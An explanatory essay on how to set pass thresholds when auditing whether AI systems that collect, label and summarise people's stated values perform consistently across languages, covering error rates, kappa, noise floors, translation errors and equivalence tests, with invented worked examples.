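# Setting pass thresholds for the cross-lingual fidelity of AI systems that process people's values

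## What is tested and what a pass threshold decides

A value-processing system is an AI system that collects, translates, labels, summarises or combines what people say about their values and preferences. Most run on large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text and able to converse or sort documents in dozens of languages. AI companies and research groups use value-processing systems to gather opinion across many countries, and Canada's government has used language models to sort the replies to a public consultation.

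Cross-lingual fidelity is the degree to which such a system handles a view according to the view's content rather than the language it was stated in. If two people object to the same dam for the same reason, one in English and one in Swahili, a system with high fidelity records the same objection twice. A system with low fidelity might record one as an objection and the other as mild concern.

A fidelity audit gives the system comments whose meaning the auditor already knows and counts its mistakes in each language. Because every system makes some mistakes, someone has to set a pass threshold, the value that a measurement must reach or stay below before the auditor accepts a language. A threshold such as "no more than 8% errors" decides, for example, whether the system may process Swahili comments on its own. Counting the errors is mostly technical work, but deciding how many misreadings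 of other people's views to tolerate is a judgement, and the number alone does not show the reasons for it.

### From interview to result

In December 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to talk to an AI interviewer about what they want from AI and what they fear. Over one week, 80,508 people in 159 countries did so, in 70 languages. Anthropic published the results in March 2026 in *What 81,000 people want from AI*, which it believes to be the largest and most multilingual qualitative study ever. Claude asked the questions, classified the answers and picked out representative quotations. A small team of researchers then analysed the material and checked the chosen quotations for identifying details. Because Claude models did so much of the work, a weakness in a particular language could cause errors at several stages without an independent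 check to catch them.

The interview is the earliest of those points. According to Anthropic, researchers set the goals of a study, Claude drafts questions that the researchers finalise, and Claude then interviews each participant live in their own language, adjusting its follow-up questions as it goes. Metheney and Yehle (2024), who studied the use of generative AI to translate survey instruments, note that good survey questions are hard to write, and harder still when the survey will run in several linguistic and cultural settings. The follow-ups matter at least as much as the prepared questions. Many of Anthropic's respondents first talked about productivity, and mentioned time with their families or financial independence only when the interviewer asked what lay behind it. If the interviewer probed less persistently in Swahili than in English, more Swahili speakers would be left in the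 category "professional excellence". No later check of the labels would catch this, because the labels would match the transcripts.

Cotter, De and Kumar (2026), in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI’s Contributions*, observe that the company did not specify the prompts behind the follow-up questions, so outsiders have little basis for assessing them. Their larger objection is that a machine without a life of its own cannot reach the mutual understanding that good interviewing needs. That may be right, but it applies equally in English and Swahili, so an audit of cross-lingual fidelity would not settle it.

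Translation may be a separate step or happen unnoticed within another one. The quotations on the study's page appear in English, so any that were originally in another language must have been translated at some point. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025), which accompanies an earlier study of Claude conversations, reproduces the prompt used to get the topic of each conversation from Claude. The prompt includes an instruction to answer in English. A system can therefore be translating when its designers think it is only labelling. Translation may remove a hedge or turn a polite refusal into lukewarm agreement.

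Labelling forces an open answer into a category. In the 2025 interviews, Claude gave each respondent one main category for the question "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" but could assign several for fears. It also rated each transcript's attitude to AI from 1 to 7, and the study counts a rating of 5 or more as positive. If Claude interprets the courteous phrasing usual in one language as slightly more enthusiastic than the speaker meant, it will give some people a 5 who should get a 4, and their country will look more optimistic than it is.

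Summaries distort mainly by leaving things out. A system could label every comment correctly and still draw its themes and quotations from the languages it processes best, leaving some speakers represented only in the percentages. Such omissions are hard to score because a set of comments has many acceptable summaries.

Aggregation produces the figures that people quote. Anthropic reports that 18% of respondents in Sub-Saharan Africa voiced no concerns about AI, compared with 8% in North America. It suggests several reasons why attitudes are generally more positive in poorer countries, including that early adopters there are enthusiasts and that AI has not yet visibly entered many people's daily work. Those reasons may well be correct, but a classifier that missed concerns more often in the languages of one region would also raise that region's share of people without concerns, and readers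 cannot distinguish the two explanations from the percentages alone. Region is also a poor proxy for language, since many respondents in Nigeria or Uganda presumably answered in English.

Labels also get reused. A month later, Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) used the same interviews to relate people's occupations to their fear of losing their jobs. Claude inferred the occupations and career stages from remarks in the interviews, and Anthropic acknowledges that these inferences could be wrong. The labels may also influence decisions. Anthropic says that findings from the interviewer help shape how it builds Claude and that it shares them with policymakers. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues*, a programme of online discussions with participants around the world, explicitly aims to use what participants say to steer model development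 and AI policy.

### Checks that developers already make

The main text of the 80,508-interview study compares regions but gives no error rate for any language, so readers can't tell from it how accurately Claude classified answers in, say, Korean or Amharic. The study describes its methods and limitations in an appendix.

Anthropic's 2025 study of emotional conversations checked Claude's labels against those of human raters. Anthropic refined its definitions and prompts until the two agreed on more than 80% of labels, a level it called satisfactory. In the final check, three people first labelled 11 conversations and discussed their disagreements, then labelled 100 more independently. Claude matched them on 84.3% of labels for the type of conversation, 89.8% for whether Claude had pushed back against the user, and 93.9% for whether the user mainly wanted a piece of content written.

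That 80% is a fairly typical pass threshold, a round number with no stated reason. The check also has no breakdown by language, and an overall figure can hide low agreement in some languages. If Claude had matched the raters on 79 of 90 English conversations but only 5 of 10 in other languages (an invented split), the total would still have been 84%.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* labelled the values that Claude expressed in 309,815 conversations across 20 languages, again using Claude as the labeller. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, Anthropic tested the method by manual review and on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but did not rule out remaining bias. Translating the same conversations is the right kind of test because it changes the language while keeping the content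 fixed. It gives an estimate of the bias, but someone still has to decide how large a bias is too large.

### A model's own values and its reading of other people's

The July study was mainly about whether a model should give the same moral answers in every language, which is a separate question from fidelity, though the two are easy to confuse. It found that Claude expressed more warmth in Hindi and Arabic and more rigor in English and Russian, even after the researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the user's expressed values. A Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker who show Claude the same business plan could therefore form different opinions of its quality. Anthropic is not sure how much of this variation is desirable. Conversational norms differ between languages, and a model that ignored them might serve people worse.

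Researchers outside the company have not settled the matter either. *Polyglots or Multitudes* (Labat, Ollion and Yvon, 2026) found that models' answers to value-laden multiple-choice questions vary by language, but only for certain questions. *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) argues that the meaning of consistency depends on the subject. A model has made a mistake if its answer to a factual question changes with the language, but when a judgement depends on culture, one might hope that a model speaking Arabic would reflect the outlook of Arabic speakers.

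They tested that hope on GPT-4o-mini, an older, small OpenAI model, by giving it moral questions from two international surveys in the languages each country's survey had used. The answers varied by language but did not reproduce the differences between populations. They matched best for English-speaking and Western European countries, and they understated the moral differences between Western countries and the rest. So even someone who wants a model to express local views cannot assume that it does so because its answers vary by language.

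An audit of cross-lingual fidelity tests how a system reads another person's comment, and how it should do this is much less contested. The speaker already had a view before the system read the comment, and competent speakers of the language can usually establish what the comment meant. In the terms of Vicario and colleagues, reading is therefore close to the subjects where an answer can be checked. A person may think that Claude should discuss divorce differently in Arabic and in English, and still insist that it count an Arabic "no" as a no.

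The two questions are related, because a model that is warmer in Hindi might interview Hindi speakers more encouragingly or rate their transcripts as more cheerful. The language a model reasons in can also affect its verdicts. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, gave models moral dilemmas in English and Chinese and separately varied the language in which the models wrote out their reasoning. For the nine models that they could test in all four combinations, changing the language of the dilemma shifted verdicts by 3.5 percentage points, and changing the language of the reasoning shifted them by 7.2.

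The study tested moral verdicts rather than readings of comments, so its design transfers but the sizes of its effects do not. An auditor ought to know whether the system reasons about a Swahili comment in Swahili or in English, because it may behave like a different system in each case. Li and colleagues also decline to name a universal cut-off for instability. They write that what counts as a high rate of changed verdicts has to be calibrated to the subject, the importance of the task and the tolerance for risk.

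### An invented consultation

In an invented example, a government asks the public about a proposal and receives 10,000 comments, each either for or against. An AI system will label the comments and count them.

| Language | Comments | True support | Supporters | System's error rate | Single translator's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7,000 | 48% | 3,360 | 5% | 3% |
| Spanish | 2,000 | 52% | 1,040 | 6% | 5% |
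| Swahili | 1,000 | 70% | 700 | 9% | 10% |
| All | 10,000 | 51% | 5,100 | | |

True support is what a perfect reader would find, which nobody knows in a real consultation. The error rates come from a separate test on 400 comments in each language. Qualified human speakers settled on a reading of each comment, which serves as its reference label. The error rate is the share of test comments that the system labels differently from the reference. The system got 20 of 400 wrong in English, 24 in Spanish and 36 in Swahili. Professional translators, each working alone and scored against the same reference labels, got 12, 20 and 40 wrong. Other measures exist, such as kappa, which corrects for chance agreement between two labellers, but a plain error rate is enough to show the difficulty.

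The system's error rate in Swahili is nearly twice its rate in English, but Swahili is also the only language in which it does better than a professional human translator. A flat limit of 8% accepts English and Spanish and rejects Swahili, while a limit of 10% accepts all three, and nothing in the table supports choosing 8% over 10%.

### Who pays for a wrong verdict

A test on 400 comments only estimates the true error rate, which is the rate the system would show over all comments of that kind. The auditor can therefore accept a language whose true error rate is too high (a false pass) or reject one whose true error rate is acceptable (a false fail).

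A limit of 8% allows up to 32 errors in 400. If the true error rate is 10%, the language will still pass about one time in ten by chance. If the true rate is 7%, the auditor will reject the language a little under one time in five. A stricter limit makes wrong passes rarer but wrong rejections more common, and a looser limit does the reverse, so reducing both requires a larger test.

A false pass first harms the people whom the system misreads. The system records something other than what they said, and they will normally never find out, because nobody sends them their label. If the errors mostly run in one direction, they can also change the result, which harms everyone who has to live with it. In the invented consultation, support is only 100 comments above half. The organisation that runs the system saves money on human readers and has no particular reason to notice that anything went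 wrong.

If a rejected language gets human readers, a false fail mainly affects that organisation, which pays for translators it did not need. Even then, the language's speakers could be worse off, because in the example a single translator would misread slightly more Swahili comments than the system. If the government drops the language instead, this harms its speakers far more than a 9% error rate would. Without the 1,000 Swahili comments, 4,400 of the remaining 9,000 comments (48.9%) support the proposal, so a proposal with majority support appears to lack it. The auditor therefore cannot weigh false passes against false fails before knowing what will happen to a language that fails.

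### Two ways to avoid choosing a number

Requiring zero errors would not solve the problem, because every language in the example would fail, including English, and so would the human translators. The rule would reject every available way of reading the comments and give no basis for choosing between them.

Some of the errors are also debatable. One reader may take "Fine, once they have repaired the road" as support and another as opposition, and the reference label records how a few people resolved it. The raters in Anthropic's 2025 study found it hard to agree exactly on a conversation's topic because people discussed several subjects together, so the researchers allowed more than one topic per conversation. A test also cannot prove that a system is perfect. A system that made no mistakes on 400 comments might still, at the usual 95% confidence, have a true error rate of up to about 0.75%,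 or some 75 misread comments in 10,000.

An auditor can also compare each language with English and pass it if a statistical test finds no significant difference, meaning that the observed gap is no larger than chance would readily produce. The gap may then be small, or the test's sample may have been too small to detect it.

In the invented data, Swahili's error rate is 4 points above that of English. With 400 comments in each language, treated as independent samples, a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.03. This is below the conventional limit of 0.05, so the difference is significant and Swahili fails. If the auditor had tested only 100 comments in each language and seen the same percentages, the p-value would have been about 0.27, and Swahili would have passed even though the system was no better. This gives an organisation that wants a pass a reason to run small tests.

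Very large tests have the opposite problem. With 40,000 comments in each language, a gap between 5.0% and 5.5% would be statistically significant, so a language would fail over a half-point difference that might not matter to anyone. The auditor needs evidence that the gap is small enough. An equivalence test can provide it, but only after someone has set the margin, the largest acceptable difference between the two languages.

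## The measurements a threshold can be applied to

A margin such as "no more than 4 points worse than English" could refer to the error rate against reference labels, the share of labels that change when a comment is translated, or a chance-corrected agreement score. A system can pass on one of these measurements and fail on another, so the auditor has to specify which one the margin applies to.

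Most evidence on how these measurements behave across languages comes from studies of LLM judges, language models that grade texts or mark answers correct or incorrect. Like a labelling system, a judge reads a text and returns one of a few labels. The evidence is thin, though. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that 650 papers in the main computational linguistics archive mention LLM judges. Only 33 focused on multilingual settings or on low-resource languages (those with little text to train on), and these often lacked adequate human checks.

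### Errors against reference labels

The error rate, used in the invented consultation, is the most direct measurement, but it is expensive because someone has to find and pay qualified speakers of every language to decide on the reference labels.

An error rate counts all mistakes equally, whether the system misreads a strong objection or a mild one. It also ignores the direction of errors, so 36 Swahili errors that cancel out count the same as 36 that all misclassify supporters as opponents.

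The mix of comments in the test matters too. Suppose that 380 of the 400 Swahili test comments support the proposal. A system that labels everything "for" then makes 20 errors, or 5%, and passes a limit of 8% while misreading every opponent. To avoid this, *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends averaging the share of correct labels among supporters and the share among opponents. The system that always answers "for" gets 100% and 0%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, no better than random guessing. Balanced accuracy is noisier, however, because with only 20 opponents in the test, changing the label of one of them moves it by 2.5 points.

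### Agreement between versions of the same comment

With a parallel test set, the auditor can run the system on the English and Swahili versions of each comment and count how often the two labels match. This takes little work because nobody has to decide which label is correct. Without correct labels to compare against, however, the auditor cannot detect when the system gives the same wrong label in both languages.

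Suppose the 400 comments in the invented test are parallel. If the 20 English errors are all among the 36 Swahili ones, the labels differ on 16 comments and the system is 96% consistent. If no comment is misread in both languages, the labels differ on 56 comments and consistency falls to 86%, although the error rates are the same. A system that misread the same 80 comments in both languages would be 100% consistent with an error rate of 20% in each.

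In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) offer a way to measure consistency across languages separately from accuracy. They asked models factual questions in several languages and recorded whether both answers in each pair were correct, only one was, or neither was. A more accurate model is bound to become more consistent, so they calculated how much consistency its accuracy alone would predict and looked for any excess. One of their methods, which takes a vote among answers reached through many languages, was about 6 points more consistent than its accuracy predicted.

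An auditor can sort a system's readings the same way. Suppose the invented system reads 356 comments correctly in both languages, 32 in only one, and 12 in neither, making it 92% consistent. Of the 32, it gets 24 right in English and wrong in Swahili, and 8 the other way round. These counts are more informative than the 92% figure because they separate the errors that come with Swahili from those the system makes anyway. Two wrong readings of the same comment must match if there are only two labels, but with ten categories they can differ, and the auditor should then report how often they do.

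### Kappa and the frequency of labels

Two labellers who nearly always answer "for" will often agree even if neither reads the comments. Kappa is a family of statistics that tries to discount such agreement:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement, and pₑ is the share expected if the labellers kept their usual label frequencies but assigned labels at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Cohen's kappa is for two labellers, and Fleiss' kappa is for more than two. Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure that also works when some labels are missing.

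The discount depends on how common each label is. The table below uses invented data to compare the system's labels with the reference labels in three Swahili tests. The system makes 36 errors in each test, and it mislabels supporters and opponents at nearly the same rate in the tests that include both.

| Reference labels | Errors among supporters | Errors among opponents | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Kappa |
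|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 for, 200 against | 18 | 18 | 91% | 91% | 0.82 |
| 380 for, 20 against | 34 | 2 | 91% | 90.5% | 0.46 |
| 400 for, none against | 36 | none possible | 91% | undefined | 0 |

In the test with 20 opponents, the reference labels are "for" 95% of the time and the system's labels 87% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.95 × 0.87 + 0.05 × 0.13, or about 0.83, which leaves little room for observed agreement to exceed it. When every comment comes from a supporter, kappa is zero no matter how well the system classifies comments, because observed and chance agreement are both 0.91.

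Kappa is still useful, since it correctly gives zero to a system that labels everything "for". Problems arise when people compare kappas from tests with different mixes of labels, or apply one cut-off to all of them.

Ratings can agree closely and still have a low kappa. Statisticians have known this as the kappa paradox since 1990, and it recurs in research on language models. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports a kappa of −0.11 between ratings that matched exactly 78.6% of the time and were never more than one point apart. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 LLM judges, and on one benchmark exact agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points for every judge. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 84.9% exact agreement and a kappa of 0.51, so a reader's opinion of it would depend heavily on which figure they saw.

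*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa and alpha. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa from its main results and reports raw agreement with PABAK and Gwet's AC1, which are more reliable than kappa when one label dominates. For two labels, PABAK is 2pₒ − 1, which fixes chance agreement at one half. *Balanced Accuracy* argues that correcting for chance is irrelevant once the true label is known. That seems right for an audit with reference labels. Kappa is still useful for measuring agreement between human labellers when the true label hasn't been settled, as long as the label frequencies are reported with it.

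### The 2025 study of multilingual judges

The best-known figure on cross-lingual consistency is the Fleiss' kappa reported in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025). The paper tested five models that newer ones have since overtaken (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Qwen 2.5 and Aya Expanse) on five tasks covering 25 languages in all. Each model judged the same answers in several languages, either as correct or incorrect or, in another round, on a scale from 1 to 5. Fu and Liu calculated kappa by treating each language as a separate rater.

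They report an average of about 0.3 and conclude that language models are not yet reliable judges of multilingual text. The values in their results table are somewhat lower, averaging 0.24 for the yes/no verdicts and 0.17 for the grades. Here are four of the yes/no results, with the raw agreement between languages calculated from the kappa formula. XQuAD consists of reading-comprehension questions, and WikiLingua consists of summaries.

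| Judge and task | Accuracy | Fleiss' kappa | Implied raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, XQuAD | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
| GPT-4o, XQuAD | 92.0% | 0.37 | 91% |
| Aya Expanse, WikiLingua | 89.9% | 0.34 | 88% |
| GPT-4o, WikiLingua | 65.6% | 0.54 | 79% |

A kappa threshold of 0.4 would fail GPT-3.5 on XQuAD, where it was almost always right, and pass GPT-4o on WikiLingua, where it was wrong about a third of the time. The tasks differ, but even on WikiLingua alone, the threshold would fail Aya Expanse, the more accurate model, and pass GPT-4o. GPT-4o's 0.54 on WikiLingua is the only one of the 50 kappas in the main results table that exceeds 0.4.

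The cause is the test set. Fu and Liu used only correct answers, because wrong answers that match across languages are hard to obtain. A perfect judge would mark every answer correct in every language. Observed and chance agreement would then both be 1, and kappa would be zero divided by zero. GPT-3.5 came close to this on XQuAD, where it accepted 97.7% of the answers. Chance agreement was therefore 0.977² + 0.023², or about 95.4%, and actual agreement was barely higher, at 96%. GPT-4o rejected so many WikiLingua summaries that chance agreement was only about 55%, so actual agreement could exceed it by enough to produce a respectable kappa.

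The low figure for GPT-3.5 does show that its few errors mostly fell on different questions in different languages, whereas GPT-4o tended to reject the same summaries in every language. Fu and Liu suspect that GPT-4o applied stricter standards, and they may be right. But an auditor who wants few misreadings would not choose a measure that scores a judge higher for repeating its errors across languages.

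Kappa also varied with the instructions. When GPT-4o graded XQuAD answers, its kappa ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 depending on the grading rubric and whether the prompt asked for an explanation. Whether it passed a cut-off of 0.3 would therefore have depended on the prompt's wording as much as on the model.

### Newer judges

*Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, 2026) fixed the main flaw by pairing each multiple-choice question once with its correct answer and once with a wrong one, in 23 languages. It compared GPT-6.1, the smaller Qwen3.8-27B, and Jev, a cheap model that outputs the probability of each verdict instead of text.

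| Judge | Same verdict as in English | Fleiss' kappa | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 97.8% | 0.95 | 96.1% |
| Jev | 93.4% | 0.81 | 89.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 0.63 | 82.9% |

When half the answers are wrong, kappa and accuracy rank the judges in the same order. The test changed along with the models, so the rise in kappa from about 0.3 to 0.95 does not measure progress alone. The 96% agreement that gave GPT-3.5 a kappa of 0.14 would give about 0.92 if the verdicts were evenly split. A kappa threshold of 0.4 would now pass all three judges, including Qwen, which has a 17% error rate.

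Averages also hide large differences between languages. Among low-resource languages, Jev gave the same verdict as in English 96.8% of the time in Albanian but only 77.5% in Yoruba. Liu and colleagues also found that, in low-resource languages, 10.5% of Jev's verdicts went from right in English to wrong, and 1.4% went from wrong to right. Most of Jev's new errors were acceptances of wrong answers, while Qwen's were mainly rejections of right ones. Two systems with the same consistency could therefore err in opposite directions.

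These were questions of fact. On another benchmark, where people rated the quality of responses in 47 language varieties, GPT-6.1's choice matched people's preference only 72% of the time. Reading an opinion probably lies between the two tasks, so neither figure can replace a test on real comments.

*When Languages Disagree* (Fu and Lu, 2026) also balanced right and wrong answers, and it reports accuracy beside kappa because a judge may be consistently wrong. For GPT-4.1 on a test of story understanding, it reports 94.6% accuracy and a kappa of 0.29, which are inconsistent. If each language version is wrong on 5.4% of items, two versions can differ on at most 10.8%, and with evenly split labels kappa should be at least about 0.78. Either the labels were less balanced than described or the calculation worked differently. An auditor can run the same check on any report that gives both figures.

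Some studies compare rankings instead. *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (Chung and Freienthal, 2026) reports a test in which six models wrote customer-support conversations in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian under the same instructions, and GPT-5-mini scored 100 conversations per model and language. The paper reports that rankings for grammar, readability and fluency stayed stable across languages, but rankings for coherence did not, with a rank correlation of −0.06 between Estonian and Hungarian and −0.17 between Finnish and Hungarian.

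That breakdown is doubtful. The paper's average coherence scores rank the six models almost identically in all three languages. Apart from a tie, at most one pair of models changes places between any two languages. An appendix also describes coherence as stable between Finnish and Hungarian. Many scores are close to the maximum of 3, where tiny differences can reorder models.

All six models scored lower on grammar in Estonian than in Finnish or Hungarian, but their order hardly changed, so a ranking would not show the drop. The study cannot show whether the models wrote worse Estonian or the judge marked it more harshly, because the conversations were written separately in each language rather than translated.

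The language of the instructions can also matter. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, gave four older open models the same texts in 27 languages. Writing the instructions in the language of the text instead of English raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.83 on a five-point scale and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. Chung and Freienthal translated their instructions into Estonian and saw almost no change. Since the effect depends on the model, a pass should apply only to the model and instructions tested, and changing either calls for a new test.

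### Similarity scores for summaries

A summary has no single correct version, so auditors often score how closely two summaries match. In *Found in Translation*, Gupta, Mehta and colleagues (2025) did this for long answers to 150 factual questions in 30 languages. They translated each answer into English, used a model to split it into separate claims, and calculated its precision, which is the share of those claims that the tested model's English answer supported.

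Precision alone misses omissions, because a short, vague answer can have every claim supported and still leave out most of the content. In one example from Gupta and colleagues, a model explained Mendel's laws of inheritance in 365 words in English and in the equivalent of 85 in Hindi. They therefore also calculated recall, the share of the claims in the English answer that the other answer supports, and combined precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R). An answer with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5 scores 0.67.

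For summaries of people's views, recall should have its own threshold, since omission is the more likely failure. But recall weights every claim equally. If a set of Swahili comments contains ten claims and the summary omits "only if the road is repaired first", recall falls by a tenth, just as it would if the summary omitted a remark about the length of the consultation form.

The English answer also serves as the standard, so an answer that corrects an English mistake loses points. It is also unclear what score a fully faithful answer would get. When Gupta and colleagues translated English answers into ten other languages and back, the results scored between 0.86 and 0.94 against the originals, although nobody had meant to change the content. GPT-4o, an older model, averaged 0.68 across the 30 languages. How much of the 0.32 shortfall from a perfect score comes from language is unclear,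 because the study did not include a comparison of two English answers to the same question.

### The noise floor

Asking twice in English would have measured the noise floor, the difference that appears when the language stays the same. The auditor can measure it by running the system again on identical comments, which shows how much the output varies by itself, or by having people reword the comments without changing their meaning, which also shows how sensitive the system is to phrasing. Rewording is the fairer comparison for translation, because a translated comment always has new wording as well as a new language.

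In the invented test, the system labeled 32 of 400 comments (8%) differently in English and Swahili. Suppose it also changes its label on 12 comments (3%) when English speakers reword the English versions. That leaves roughly 5 percentage points that rewording does not explain. This figure is approximate because both percentages come from a sample and rewording may change a comment less than translation does.

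The subtraction applies to measures of disagreement, not to the error rate. If the system misreads a Swahili speaker's comment because of an unusual phrase, that is still an error, so the 9% rate needs no adjustment. Neither does the 4-point gap between the English and Swahili error rates. Random label changes are as likely to widen that gap as to narrow it, so they make it less certain but not larger on average.

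*Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) measured how strongly ten small open models preferred stereotyped sentences in English and seven other languages. Rewording the English items moved a model's average score by about 0.008, which is the floor for comparing languages. The Spanish average was 0.007 below English, no more than rewording produces. An audit that reported only the eight averages, without this floor, would have presented the Spanish gap as a finding. The Korean, Swahili and Hindi averages were 0.026 to 0.030 below English, clearly more than the floor.

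Part of this floor arises because an absolute gap can't be negative, so random changes alone make the expected gap greater than zero. If the changes on individual items have a standard deviation σ, the expected gap for n items is σ√(2/(πn)). With the study's standard deviation of about 0.20 and 360 items, the expected gap is about 0.008. More items lower the floor, and Kumar estimates that reliably detecting a gap of 0.02 would take about 850 items per language.

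The averages also concealed changes in individual items. An item's English score had a correlation of 0.48 with its score after rewording, but only 0.23 with its score after translation. Comments in two languages can likewise have similar average scores but quite different individual ones, which is a reason to compare them one by one.

Kumar also tested whether the audit could detect a real difference by adding shifts of known size to the data. The audit found a shift of 0.06 in 94% of runs but a shift of 0.02 in only 19%. When Kumar deliberately restored two labelling mistakes, every gap looked like noise. An audit of comments could likewise pass a system because the audit itself is broken. One safeguard is to plant a known number of wrong labels in the system's output and check that the audit finds them.

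### Errors that come from translating the test

Parallel test sets usually start in one language, and the auditor has to translate them. If a translation changes a comment's meaning but the auditor keeps the original reference label, the system loses a point for labeling the translated comment correctly.

Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, estimated how much translation errors affect models' scores on well-known tests that DeepL, a translation program, had translated into European languages. In one item about moral judgement, DeepL translated the English "Wrong" as the French "Faux", which means factually false. The researchers used several language models to mark the translation errors. They compared how often eight other models correctly answered items with errors and items without them, allowing for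 whether each model could solve the English original.

Accuracy was about 6 to 8 points lower on items with a translation error. Of the translated answers analysed, 63% came from items that GPT-5.2 marked as having at least one error, which implies an overall loss of about 4.3 points. This is an association, not a proven cause, and the tests contain exam questions rather than opinions. Still, the loss is about as large as the gap between English and Swahili in the invented consultation.

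When Thellmann and colleagues estimated scores without translation errors, the ranking of the tested models hardly changed. A stable ranking is reassuring for choosing the best model, but it does not help with applying a threshold, because passing depends on the score itself and translation errors lower every model's score.

Checking translations before the test is therefore part of the measurement. Kumar had Claude Opus 5.5 judge all 2,497 translated items, and it rated 69% as fully preserving the intended contrast. In Korean only 55% did, mostly because the two sentences in a pair had different levels of politeness. Across all languages, the drop beyond what rewording caused was 0.020 with every translation included and 0.018 with only the faithful ones, so bad translations explained little of it. Reporting both figures shows readers how much the verdict depends on the translator.

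The auditor can also have Swahili speakers label the Swahili version without seeing the English label. If their label for a comment differs from the English one, the translation is at fault, and the auditor should remove the comment from the parallel test. A separate set of comments originally written in Swahili avoids translation and includes phrasing that translators seldom produce. But the Swahili and English comments then differ in content as well as language, so a gap between their error rates may only reflect that one set was harder to read.

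## Equivalence margins between languages

Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test assumes that the difference between two languages is too large unless there is strong evidence otherwise. This removes the incentive to run small tests. Suppose an auditor tests 100 comments in each language and finds 5 errors in both. An ordinary test would find no significant difference, but an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points would still not pass the language, because a sample this small cannot rule out a true gap of 5 points.

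Equivalence tests first appeared in drug research, according to *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook. The usual version, TOST (two one-sided tests), dates from 1987.

### The two one-sided tests

The auditor begins by setting the margin, here 5 percentage points. Let d be the true difference in error rates, the second language minus English. The auditor then tries to reject two hypotheses:

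- d ≥ 5, meaning that the system is worse in the second language by at least the margin
- d ≤ −5, meaning that it is better by at least the margin

If the data reject both, the true difference lies somewhere between −5 and 5, and the language passes. The test needs the observed gap and its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary from sample to sample. For error rates p₁ and p₂ from separate samples of n₁ and n₂ comments:

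SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

In the invented consultation, the system misreads 5% of 400 English test comments and 6% of 400 Spanish ones. The gap is 1 point, with a standard error of about 1.6 points. Spanish passes if two one-sided tests at the 5% level reject both a gap of 5 points or more and a gap of −5 points or less. Each test rejects when the observed gap is more than 1.645 standard errors inside the margin. The observed gap is 2.5 standard errors below 5 and 3.7 above −5, so Spanish passes.

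A confidence interval gives the same result as the two tests with less work. The auditor takes the gap plus and minus 1.645 standard errors, which for Spanish gives −1.7 to 3.7 points, and passes the language if the whole interval lies between −5 and 5. This is a 90% interval because each test has a 5% error rate, which leaves 5% beyond each end. The two tests need no correction for multiple comparisons because the language has to pass both.

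Swahili, with 9% errors, has a gap of 4 points and a standard error of 1.8.

| | Spanish | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Gap to English | 1 point | 4 points |
| 90% interval for the gap | −1.7 to 3.7 | 1.0 to 7.0 |
| Ordinary significance test | no significant difference | significantly worse |
| Equivalence test, 5-point margin | passes | does not pass |

With enough data, a language can pass even though its error rate is significantly higher than English's. If the auditor had tested 10,000 comments in each language and found the same error rates of 5% and 6%, Spanish would be clearly worse than English and also clearly inside the margin.

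In *NOLLI*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) gave language models 2,400 logic puzzles in English and 2,400 in Korean, generated by the same programs with the same settings, and set a margin of 10 points in advance. For the 12 models that scored well enough to compare, accuracy in English ranged from 2.7 points below Korean to 5.0 points above it, and all 12 passed. On three kinds of puzzle where the items matched one to one, four models showed a nominally significant difference of up to 4.8 points, still within the margin. Choi and colleagues point out that equivalence within 10 points does not imply equal accuracy. An audit report should likewise print the margin next to the verdict, because "equivalent to English" means little without it.

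### One side or two

If the system had made no errors on the 400 Swahili comments, the gap would be −5 points, the interval would extend to −6.8, and Swahili would fail the equivalence test because its error rate would be too low.

A non-inferiority test avoids this by dropping the second hypothesis and testing only whether the system is worse than the comparator by more than the margin. Only the upper end of the interval then matters. It is 3.7 for Spanish and 7.0 for Swahili, so the verdicts stay the same. A non-inferiority test can also require less data. In an example from *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a one-sided test needs 70 people in each group, compared with 88 for a two-sided test.

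For error rates, the one-sided test suits an audit better. Fidelity does concern differences in both directions, and a system that reads Swahili better than English underserves English speakers. The remedy is to give English its own limit, because failing Swahili would not help English speakers.

The two-sided test is right for measurements where neither a higher nor a lower value is better. If a system rates attitudes from 1 to 7, as Claude did in Anthropic's interviews, making Hindi speakers sound more cheerful than they are distorts the result as much as making them sound gloomier. Overstating the share of comments labelled "for" also distorts the result as much as understating it. An auditor who measures both errors and ratings on one parallel test set may need a one-sided test for the errors and a two-sided test for the ratings.

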